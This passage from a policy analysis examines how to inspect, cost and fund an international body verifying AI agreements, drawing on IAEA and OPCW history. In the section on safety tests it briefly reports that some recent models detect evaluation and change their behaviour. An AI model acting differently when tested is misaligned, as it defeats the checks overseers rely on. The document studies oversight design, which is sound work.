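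An inspected state has limited means of appeal. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, assesses institutions partly by whether the people affected can challenge, review and override decisions, a test taken from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Under the standard NPT safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board must give a state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it before making a finding. The state can take most disputes about the agreement to arbitration, but not a finding that the IAEA cannot verify that the state has diverted no nuclear material. Letting an arbitrator review the facts, with a short deadline, would make such findings harder to dismiss as political, but it would also give a guilty state another way to delay.

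### Whether payment buys control

The clearest case of a large payer getting its way is the removal of José Bustani, the Brazilian diplomat who was the OPCW's first Director-General. The members unanimously gave him a second term in 2000, but two years later the United States, which paid 22 percent of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and demanded that he leave. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention. Membership would have brought OPCW inspectors to Iraq, which would have complicated the American case for war.

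In March 2002 the United States asked the Executive Council to declare that it had no confidence in him. Only 17 of the 41 members voted in favour, short of the 28 required. The United States then called a special session of all members, where dismissal required two thirds of those voting. On 22 April the conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The 48 were about a third of the organisation's 145 members, so he would have kept his post under the council's rule, which required two thirds of all members.

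Money was part of the pressure, since the organisation was already short of cash and many delegations feared that it would not survive if the United States stopped paying. But the United States also had to win votes, and it was helped by a rule that left the 43 governments that abstained out of the count. In 2003 the International Labour Organization's administrative tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies, ruled the dismissal unlawful. It awarded Bustani his lost salary and €50,000 in damages, but by then he had been replaced.

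The United States had less success at the IAEA. In March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The American government had relied on those documents. It later opposed his third term but found no rival with enough support, and the board reappointed him in 2005. The United States also spent two years trying to get Iran's case sent to the Security Council while ElBaradei's inspectors continued their work and the Europeans negotiated. China, by now the second-largest payer, voted against the resolutions on Iran in June 2025 and September 2026, but both passed.

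A large payer that loses a vote can still put pressure on the majority, as the United States did after an earlier defeat. In 1982, a year after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the General Conference narrowly rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation. The United States walked out and suspended its participation and payments. It returned a few months later with an assurance that Israel was still a full member.

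Getmansky found no sign that countries closer to the United States received more technical cooperation aid from the IAEA. If the United States directed that aid, its friends should have received more. Her data covered 157 countries from 2004 to 2012, and she used votes in the UN General Assembly to measure how closely each country's preferences matched American ones.

For countries far from the American position, serving on the board raised the chance of receiving aid by about 10 percentage points, and so did accepting the Additional Protocol. Among countries that received aid, a designated board member with views about as distant as South Africa's got 77 percent more than a similar country without such a seat (plausible range 21 to 159 percent). The United Arab Emirates received less than $100,000 a year until 2009, when it signed the protocol and received $455,700.

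Getmansky interprets this as a trade, in which aid goes to states that would not cooperate without it. If she is right, the largest payer has influence but must use aid to obtain each concession. The data also fit other explanations. The board approves the aid, so its members may be looking after their own projects. Getmansky also could not see which countries had applied and been refused. Many of America's friends are rich and never ask for help, so it is hard to tell how the IAEA would have treated their requests.

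### Protecting the inspectorate

Neither payers nor inspected states can be relied on to leave inspectors alone, so the rules have to protect inspectors from both. The IAEA's Statute forbids the Director General and staff from taking instructions from any government, and members promise not to try to influence them.

These rules protect the IAEA's Director General less, because he serves a four-year term and needs governments' votes to stay. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, counts his selection among the most consequential parts of the IAEA's governance. Seeking another post can also make him depend on governments. When Grossi ran for UN Secretary-General in 2026, he needed to avoid a veto from five governments that all sat on his board. Even if this had no effect on his reports, a single, longer term would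 be safer, with a ban on seeking certain other posts until it ends. Bustani's case suggests that dismissal should also require the votes of two thirds of all members, and that a tribunal should review the reasons before it takes effect.

Choosing the inspectors is harder, because inspectors need the host's permission to enter. The IAEA proposes names and the state can refuse them. In September 2023 Iran barred about a third of the core group of experienced inspectors there. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi condemned the decision, but the safeguards agreement allowed it. At the OPCW, a state has 30 days to reject a name on the list of inspectors and cannot object to anyone on it once an inspection has been announced. A new body could also limit how many inspectors a state may refuse each year. States could still keep out a suspected spy, but not remove a whole team that knew their plants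 well.

Confidentiality protects the inspected state from spies and business rivals, and without it many governments would not admit inspectors. IAEA staff may not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn at work. But secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a finding is fair. The IAEA's board meets in private, and the public usually learns how members voted from diplomats who speak anonymously. In June 2025 the board published its resolution on Iran and the Director General's reports behind it, so that governments and experts could examine the reasoning. A verification body could publish such documents automatically whenever it makes a finding, after removing details that would help a rival company or a bomb-maker.

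**Published methods** let a state check that inspectors are treating it like other states. The IAEA publishes its model agreements and the quantities that guide its inspections, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly what a first bomb might require. It has been less open about how it combines satellite images, trade data and intelligence from governments to decide where to inspect more closely. When it began to rely more on such judgements, Russia and others complained that they could be subjective. The secretariat had to explain its approach to the board in two long reports, in 2013 and 2014. A new inspectorate would do better to publish its criteria before the first inspection, when no government yet knows which states they will disadvantage.

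## Estimating the work and cost of verifying AI agreements

No treaty yet limits advanced AI, so the cost of verifying one depends on what governments would want inspectors to check. Counting the chips at large data centres twice a year would cost roughly €40 million a year, about half the OPCW's budget. Checking what the chips do, and whether developers have tested their models, would raise the cost to about €270 million. Stationing inspectors permanently at every large site would cost about €1.7 billion. Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as governments let them in, but most tools for checking what chips are doing need years of research.

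### What inspectors would check

Developers train a leading AI model by running thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months in a data centre. They then use similar chips to answer users' requests with the finished model, which engineers call inference. A verification body might have to check:

1. where large stocks of AI chips are
2. whether declared data centres do the work that their operators declare
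3. whether training runs stay within agreed limits
4. whether developers have carried out agreed safety tests.

MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to halt work on AI far smarter than people, has published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of more than 16 H100s, or other chips of equal power, would have to be in a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing capacity.

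A large site could break the 10²⁴ limit quickly. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at most. If 10,000 of them ran at half that speed:

time needed = 10²⁴ / (10,000 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days

An inspector who came every three months would almost never see such a run in progress. Periodic visits suit the IAEA better, because it aims to detect diversion of separated plutonium within a month and of low-enriched uranium within a year. An AI inspectorate would need records or instruments that cover the time between visits.

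A milder agreement might be no easier to verify. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* considers a deal in which the United States and China could train models of any size, as long as they declared large runs in advance and allowed monitoring. Inspectors would still have to know where the chips were and whether operators had declared all their large runs.

### Counting the chips

A chip register would record the owner and location of every AI chip from the factory onwards. This is feasible for new chips because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced production machines. Inspectors at a few plants could register new chips before they left the factory.

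Chips already in use are harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the facilities it has located hold only 15 percent of the total. Governments would have to declare the rest, and inspectors would check the declarations.

Inspectors would not have to look at every chip. If a fraction *x* of the declared chips is missing and an inspector checks *n* at random:

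chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of a site's chips are missing, checking 300 randomly chosen chips gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of noticing, whether the site is supposed to hold 10,000 chips or 100,000. So a visit to a very large site need not cost much more than a visit to a smaller one.

This work needs little new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras, if states let them in. A server could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip was within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably require chips with better protection against tampering.

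### Checking what the chips do

Operators could record every job their chips perform and immediately give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record, which would reveal any later change. Inspectors would then choose some records at random, rerun those jobs on a computer that both sides trusted, and compare the results. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* relies on this kind of random sampling to keep the extra computing low.

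The inspectors would also draw up a balance, much as the IAEA does for uranium:

unaccounted chip-hours = (chips × hours in the period) − verified chip-hours

A lower limit on the size of training runs makes verification more expensive, because inspectors have to account for more of a site's computing time. A site passes if its unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. A site with 10,000 chips has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, a run at that limit would take about 556,000 chip-hours, or 0.6 percent of the year's total, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.4 percent. If the limit were 10²⁶, a run would take 63 percent of the total, and much rougher records would be enough.

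Instruments outside the chips could support the records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes sensors that measure power use and devices that copy the data passing between chips. In a laboratory test reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) found that a sensor on a chip's power supply could distinguish declared work from undeclared training. Nobody has shown that the method works across a whole data centre.

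Another method is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. Training a model across many racks of chips requires the racks to exchange large amounts of data, while a model that answers in text sends out very little. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the capacity of today's cables between racks at about 400 gigabytes a second and suggests that 100 kilobytes a second might be enough for text. Scher and Thiergart expect that operators could install such limits with minor changes to existing technology. But operators could then no longer use those chips for other work that moves a lot of data.

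According to Baker and colleagues, security features inside the chips could reveal the most about how the chips are used, but these features pose unsolved technical problems. Owners might have to replace chips that were not secure enough.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how long it will take to develop verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) considers it possible to verify rules for data centres within a few years, if governments make a serious effort to build special hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed need years of research. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), whose authors include Chinese and Western researchers, still calls for more research and testing before governments settle on practical arrangements.

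### Whistleblowers and safety tests

Employees could report violations that instruments miss. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement, and three people who had reported the bank later shared $83 million in awards. Such a programme pays for itself if the agency can fine the offender. An international body probably could not, so it would need a separate fund for rewards, or its members would have to pay them from the fines they collect.

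Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but the programmes' value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Such programmes would be hard to rely on in a country where reporting to foreign inspectors counts as treason.

To check safety tests, inspectors must establish that the developer tested the same model it released and that the tests measured something useful. Technology can help with the first task. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic, in which the parties inspected a program together and then ran it on data they kept private from one another. An inspectorate could run agreed tests on a secret model in a similar way.

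The second task is harder because the science of testing AI is young. Some recent models can also detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Rost argues that even full access to a model and its training records does not solve this problem. An inspectorate could therefore confirm that a developer had run every agreed test and still not know whether the model was safe.

| Method | What the body would pay for | Ready to use? |
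| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip register | Clerks, software, inspectors at chip factories | Mostly |
| Site inspections | Inspectors, travel, cameras | Yes |
| Workload records | Analysts, trusted computers | Needs research |
| Sensors and network devices | Equipment for every rack | Needs research, except perhaps simple data limits |
| On-chip mechanisms | Design and security testing | Needs research, and possibly new chips |
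| Whistleblowers | Secure channels, legal help, rewards | Yes |
| Safety tests | Specialists, computing time | In part |

### The assumptions

The IAEA offers a starting price for a visit. In 2023 its regular budget provided €163.8 million for nuclear verification. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*:

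cost per activity = €163.8 million / 3,000 = about €55,000

This includes salaries, travel, cameras, laboratories and analysis at headquarters. It leaves out donations, which added about a sixth to the safeguards budget in 2022. An AI inspectorate would have no uranium samples to analyse, so the estimate assumes that an amount equal to the IAEA's laboratory spending would pay for the chip register.

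The number of sites is less certain. A 10-megawatt site, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, holds roughly 10,000 H100-equivalent chips. If each of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips counts as one H100, they would fill about 2,000 such sites. The largest data centres hold many times more chips, so the real number of sites is probably lower. There would be about 500 sites if they averaged 40,000 chips each, and about 200 if they averaged 100,000.

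The number of visits is largely a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* describes both numbers as judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, a question seismologists could not have settled. Visiting each of 500 data centres one more time a year would add €27.5 million to the total annual cost.

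The high case follows MIRI's draft, which initially gives inspectors continuous access to the chips. Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock takes 17,520 hours a year. If each works 1,600 hours, a site needs 11 people. The estimate allows €200,000 per person, half for pay and half for housing, travel and management.

AI specialists would cost more to employ than IAEA and OPCW inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at $80,000–130,000 a year and that of senior engineers at leading AI developers at $500,000–3 million. The estimate uses the bottom of the engineers' range and treats one dollar as equal to one euro, as the IAEA's tables do.

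Little evidence exists on the cost of testing a model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says it has completed about 40 evaluations, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. If CAISI had spent two years of funding, at $10 million a year, entirely on these evaluations, each would have cost about $500,000.

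The equipment estimate is based on about 100 H100-equivalents per rack, or 202,000 racks worldwide. The prices per rack are guesses, because nobody sells these devices for this purpose yet. Trusted computers are easier to price. MIRI's draft puts the 2025 cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or $31,250 each. Rerunning one ten-thousandth of the world's AI work would take 2,020 H100s. Spread over five years, they would cost €12.6 million a year, plus about €1.8 million a year for electricity at €0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

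| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | Counting chips | All four | All four, with a strict training limit |
| Sites | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| Inspection | 2 visits a year at €55,000 | 4 visits a year at €55,000 | 11 resident inspectors per site |
| Specialists | 20 | 100 | 300 |
| Models tested a year | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Equipment, replaced every 5 years | €100,000 per site | €1,000 per rack | €5,000 per rack |
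| Share of work rerun | None | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Outside research a year | €5 million | €30 million | €100 million |

### The result

| € million a year | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspections | 22 | 110 | 1,100 |
| Specialists | 10 | 50 | 150 |
| Safety tests | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Equipment at sites | 4 | 40 | 202 |
| Trusted computers | 0 | 14 | 144 |
| Research | 5 | 30 | 100 |
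| **Total** | **41** | **269** | **1,746** |

The middle case costs about 1.6 times, and the high case about ten times, what the IAEA's regular budget provides for nuclear verification in 2026. Most of the difference comes from resident inspectors, who would number 5,500, roughly twice the IAEA's entire staff.

The middle total could easily be off by a factor of two. The OPCW's 2026 verification budget works out to €158,000 per planned industry inspection, although some of that money pays for other work. At that price per visit, the middle case would cost €475 million. With 2,000 sites instead of 500, it would cost about €600 million. The number of sites matters even more in the high case, where 2,000 sites would need €4.4 billion for inspectors alone. The cost of covering more sites is a good reason for MIRI's proposal to move scattered chips into fewer monitored facilities.

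Spreading the cost of equipment over five years also obscures the startup cost. In the middle case, the body would have to buy about €265 million of sensors and computers at the outset, almost as much as its yearly budget. This startup cost would rise with the number of chips.

Even in the high case, verification would cost little compared with the size of the industry it would check. At the price of an H100, the world's 20.2 million frontier chips would cost about €630 billion, or €126 billion a year over five years. The middle case is 0.2 percent of that yearly cost, and the high case is 1.4 percent.

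The largest cost of weak verification might fall outside the inspectorate's budget. Under the arrangement Koopmanschap and Barten describe, operators must switch off hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify. Leaving a site with 40,000 chips idle for a year would waste about €250 million of hardware. A research programme that allowed one such site to stay open would save nearly as much as the whole inspectorate costs in the middle case. The site's owner would get the saving while the inspectorate paid for the research, which matters when governments decide how to divide the bill.

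### Other estimates and national institutes

Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, estimated that a body that enforced standards would cost $50–500 million a year. The middle case falls inside this range and the low case just below it. This similarity is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because Curl based the range on the budgets of existing organisations and used the IAEA as a main example. Both estimates would be wrong if AI inspections were unlike nuclear ones. Curl also thought that political feasibility would be a larger obstacle than money.

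Governments already pay for part of this work through national institutes. Curl put the UK institute's budget at £100 million in 2024 and that of its American counterpart, now CAISI, at $10 million. IFP, an American think tank, puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year and estimates that even a limited version of the centre would need $26 million a year. That estimate is close to the €25 million for safety tests in the middle case.

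These institutes mostly test models and do research, with the developers' cooperation. They do not count chips or look for undeclared training, so their budgets are of little use for estimating the cost of inspections. But they employ people who could train an international inspectorate or check its methods.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is developed by private companies, is digital and hard to detect, and changes quickly. Hatz replies that the comparison can still help identify which nuclear methods would fail. Several of these differences directly affect the cost estimate.

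AI computing is more concentrated than nuclear material. The IAEA spreads its visits over more than 1,300 facilities, while about 500 sites might hold all the frontier chips. An average site of 40,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours, so instruments that record continuously are more useful than extra visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. A price per visit is at best a rough guide to the cost of verification, and an AI inspectorate would probably spend a larger share of its budget on equipment and analysis than the IAEA does.

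Material accounting works for plutonium because removing 8 kilograms from a store leaves it 8 kilograms short, but copying a trained model leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance. Inspectors can count chips, but they cannot count models in the same way. A verification body that started work after developers had released dangerous models could limit further training but could not recover the copies.

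Nuclear inspectors can also measure what they are looking for. Under the 1987 missile treaty, they used neutron detectors to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage. A model's code and weights (the numbers that training produces) give no such external sign of what it will do (Help Net Security, *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, 2026). Power sensors may show that a data centre is training a model, but not whether the model is dangerous.

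The methods would also become outdated faster. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the OPCW's 1997 inspection procedures largely still work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. Better algorithms also let developers build a more capable model with the same number of operations, so a fixed training limit gradually permits more capable models. The budget would have to include permanent funding for research, and members would need to revise the rules far more often than they revise a treaty.

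Staffing may be the hardest part of the estimate to fulfil. Inspectors need skills close to those of the developers to judge whether a test was adequate or a workload record plausible. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the group's May meeting on verifying AI drew over 100 researchers and engineers. The middle case would need about that many specialists in one organisation. Doubling salaries would not quickly double the number of qualified people, so a new body would have to train many of its own.

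Paying specialists €500,000 would also break with the UN's pay scales, which the IAEA follows, and they would earn more than the IAEA's Director General. The body could save money by borrowing staff from governments or companies, as the IAEA does with its cost-free experts, but a specialist who expected to return to a developer would have a reason not to offend it. Adopting the OPCW's usual seven-year limit on service would force out experienced people. Shorter terms might still suit some AI posts, since knowledge of the latest systems goes out of date quickly, but the inspectorate would need permanent staff who remember how each site normally works.

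## Choosing who pays for AI verification

Almost every country would gain from checks on advanced AI, but nearly all the companies that inspectors would need to check are in the United States and China. Those companies could easily afford to pay for the checks. The middle estimate of the cost, €269 million a year, is about 0.04 percent of what four American firms planned to invest in 2026. Keeping the funding steady would be harder. If the United States withheld its share for a year, a verification body would have a quarter of its budget left if it were funded by a chip levy that governments collected, but more than three quarters if it were funded by dues on the United Nations scale. A new body should therefore bill governments for inspections, charge developers for testing their models, and build a reserve before it starts work. Governments could still recover their dues from their own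 AI companies.

### Who benefits and who creates the risk

The United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Harm from an accident or misuse could fall on any country, because cyberattacks and engineered diseases can cross borders. Most other governments cannot protect themselves by doing their own checks. The panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

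A charge based on benefit and a charge based on risk would therefore produce very different bills. Suppose losses from an AI disaster would be proportional to national income. The United States would bear about a quarter, China about a sixth, and all other countries nearly three fifths. These shares are close to the UN scale, on which they owe 22, 20 and 58 percent. If each country paid according to the chips it hosts, the shares would be roughly 75, 15 and 10 percent.

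The same assumption gives a rough idea of how much free riding to expect. Suppose that an extra €1 million of inspection would reduce expected losses worldwide by €*v* million. The United States would gain *v*/4 and China *v*/6, so:

- the United States would pay for it alone only if *v* is above 4
- the two countries would gain by paying for it together if *v* is above 2.4
- the world as a whole would gain if *v* is above 1.

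The value of *v* is unknown. If it is between 2.4 and 4, the two largest AI powers could fund verification without help, but only if they agree to share the cost. If it is below 2.4, they would also need money from other countries. Each power also wants to know what the other is training, which gives it a further reason to pay. This makes it more likely that the two could start a verification body by themselves and that other countries would let them pay for it.

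### What a non-payer could lose

Countries that do not pay for a verification body still benefit from the safety it provides, but its members could deny them chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency backed by a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. Members could add payment as a second condition. Belfield notes that controls on nuclear goods have to cover between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each item, while many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies.

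For most countries, the threat would matter far more than the bill. A country with a UN assessment rate of 1 percent would owe €2.7 million a year, about the price of 86 H100 chips. Any government that wanted a large data centre would pay that, but governments without such plans would have less to lose. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a study that found public cloud facilities in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI needs.

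The United States already attaches conditions to some technology exports. Since 2007 its Validated End User programme has let approved buyers in certain countries, at first China, receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment if they accept monitoring. A January 2025 rule would have capped the computing power companies could send to many countries, with easier terms for approved data centres. The government withdrew the rule four months later.

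Conditional access has several weaknesses, including smuggling. American prosecutors say one smuggling network moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. A seller can refuse future orders but has little control over chips it has already delivered. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals for controlling chips depend on metering and enforcement tools that no one has yet built to the necessary standard. Gomes adds that many users who lose access to monitored computing and have no alternative will turn to smuggled chips or foreign suppliers that inspectors cannot see.

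Models are even harder to withhold when developers publish their weights, because anyone can keep a copy. A model that runs only on its developer's computers is easier to cut off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. With that power, a threat to cut off countries that don't pay their dues would be credible, but countries that do pay would also worry that they might lose access over an unrelated dispute.

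The United States would be the hardest member to pressure because its companies design most of the chips and own most of the leading models. Other countries could close their markets to developers whose governments had not paid, but they would lose useful products and risk retaliation. China makes some of its own chips and wants better foreign ones, so access might persuade it to join. Exclusion would probably work on almost every member except the United States, whose default would do the most damage.

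### How today's AI bodies get their money

None of the main international bodies that assess AI has compulsory dues of its own. The UN's scientific panel has 40 experts who summarise research and do not inspect anything. Governments created it through the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). They asked the Secretary-General to provide its staff "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to add voluntary contributions. An early draft from the United Nations (2025) did not require contributions to be public, but governments added that condition before adopting the text.

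When a journalist reminded Secretary-General António Guterres in February 2026 that the UN had no resources to spare, he answered that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding", according to the UN transcript. The UN's digital technology office now coordinates the panel's secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry, as its four donors. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the report gave no amounts or conditions for the donations and did not publish the members' interests. They said this was not evidence of capture, but wanted donors to pay into a common pool so that nobody could link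 a government's gift to a particular piece of work. In September, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the panel had close links to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if those links had no effect on the panel's findings, a government that disliked an inspector's report could use similar links to dismiss it.

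Voluntary funding can remain insecure even when it has a long record. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, has relied on voluntary contributions for decades. *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* (Berwyn, 2026) describes a November 2026 open letter in which scientists working on the panel's next reports warned of a funding crunch.

The International AI Safety Report, a separate review of the research, started with one main host. The UK Government's 2024 interim edition, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, lists a government secretariat at the country's AI Safety Institute. Having one main host allowed work to begin quickly, without negotiations over how to split the costs. But a review that depends on one government can end when that government loses interest.

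Governments fund national institutes from their ordinary budgets, and the amounts have little to do with where developers are. By Curl's figures, the British institute had more than ten times the budget of its American counterpart in 2024, although the United States hosts far more of the industry. A large share of AI development therefore does not by itself lead a government to pay for checks. When British staff find a dangerous flaw in an American model, Americans benefit from work that Britain paid for.

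Companies pay for, or at least control, much of the remaining outside evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to place independent evaluators in-house with "employee-like" access. Anthropic then agreed with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Disputes soon followed over what evaluators may publish. On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for outside auditors, but the Associated Press reported that the accord relies on the companies policing themselves.

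American states have begun to require more. Illinois will require large developers to have yearly independent audits from 2028. California has created an official status for evaluators but does not require developers to hire them. Requiring audits guarantees auditors some work but does not stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor.

### Four ways to divide €269 million

The table shows four schemes applied to the middle cost estimate, counting one dollar as one euro. The dues are calculated as if every UN member joined. Under the levy and the fees, each country's companies pay in proportion to that country's share of the computing power in the panel's figures. The last column assumes the largest payer withholds its whole payment for a year while all the others pay in full.

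| € million a year | United States or its companies | China or its companies | Other countries | Left if the largest payer withholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN-style dues | 59 | 54 | 156 | 210 (78%) |
| Equal American and Chinese shares | 134.5 | 134.5 | 0 | 134.5 (50%) |
| Levy that governments collect | 202 | 40 | 27 | 67 (25%) |
| Fees that developers pay directly | 202 | 40 | 27 | 202 (75%) |

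The table's calculation for the fees is based on the largest developer paying a quarter of the total. If the US government forbade all US companies to pay, €67 million would be left, the same as for the levy.

With €210 million, the body could pay for its inspections, specialists and safety tests, which together cost €185 million, but it would have to postpone most spending on equipment and research. With €134.5 million, it could still visit all 500 sites four times a year but could pay few of the specialists who interpret the results. With €67 million, it could count chips and have some money left for other work.

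These figures leave out the likely complication that a government angry enough to stop paying might also stop admitting inspectors. The body would then have fewer inspections to fund, so it might balance its accounts on a smaller income even as the agreement collapsed.

**UN-style dues** do best in this test because they spread the cost most widely, but they depend on wide membership. If the members' UN rates added up to only 70 percent, the American share would rise to 31 percent, and an American default would leave 69 percent of the budget. Many governments might hesitate to join a body that mostly inspected two other countries, even though they would receive much of the benefit.

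**Equal shares** would be easier to start, since only two governments have to agree. China might object to paying half when it has 15 percent of the computing power. But if each country paid to inspect the other, which was partly the arrangement under New START, China would owe about five times as much as the United States. An equal split falls between that arrangement and one based on computing power, and it gives both governments the same standing.

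It would also leave the body badly exposed, so the founders should settle in advance how later members will reduce their shares. If new members pay a fraction *j* of the budget and the founders divide the rest equally:

each founder's share = (1 − *j*)/2

budget left if one founder withholds = (1 + *j*)/2

If Europe, Japan and others paid 30 percent of the budget, each founder would owe 35 percent, or €94 million, and the body would still have 65 percent of its budget if one founder defaulted. Once new members' shares reached 56 percent, each founder would pay 22 percent, the same as the ceiling on the UN scale. The body could begin with two payers and move gradually to ordinary dues without renegotiating each time a country joined.

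### What a levy would charge

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count published by Tom's Hardware. If they alone paid for the middle case:

rate = 269 million / 725 billion = 0.037 percent

A body that cost $200 million would need a charge of slightly less than 0.03 percent. Even if the middle estimate were too low by half, the rate would be under 0.08 percent. Such a charge would be too small to affect whether a company built a data centre.

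But capital spending is an unstable base. The same four firms spent about $410 billion in 2025, so the 2026 rate would have raised only €152 million that year. If spending fell back that much in a bad year, the inspectorate would have to make deep cuts even though all the existing chips still needed checking. The $725 billion also includes warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and leaves out Chinese companies.

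Two other bases are closer to what inspectors would check.

| Charge | Rate needed for €269 million | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital spending by the four firms | 0.037% | Companies already report the figures | Income follows investment booms and slumps |
| Sales of new AI chips | 0.21%, or €67 on an H100 | A few sellers could collect it | One seller or government could stop most of the money |
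| AI chips in use | €13 per chip a year | Income follows the amount to inspect | It needs a reliable chip register |

The sales figure assumes that buyers replace the world's 20.2 million frontier chips every five years at the price of an H100. Sales are growing, so the actual rate could be lower. Charging for chips in use gives owners a small reason to hide them, but anyone who breaks an arms-control agreement is unlikely to do it to save €13 on a chip that costs about €31,000.

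A yearly charge per chip needs only the register that inspectors would build anyway. A charge on the calculations that chips perform might seem fairer still, because an idle chip creates no risk, but it would need on-chip meters, which are not yet reliable enough.

Chipmakers have accepted a much higher charge. In August 2025 the US government let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue, about 70 times the sales rate in the table. At 15 percent, €1.8 billion of sales would pay for the whole inspectorate. But the money went to the American treasury, and the companies agreed because they would otherwise have lost the sales. Gomes calls the arrangement legally contested. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a charge on data centres where companies build them would probably be safer in court than a charge on chips sold abroad.

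The levy fails the withholding test because governments would collect it. A large sum paid in advance could solve this. Meta set up an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what users may post. It initially put in $130 million for six years, and it cannot take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. But the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

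An endowment large enough to live on its returns would not need topping up. If it paid out 4 percent a year:

€269 million / 0.04 = €6.7 billion

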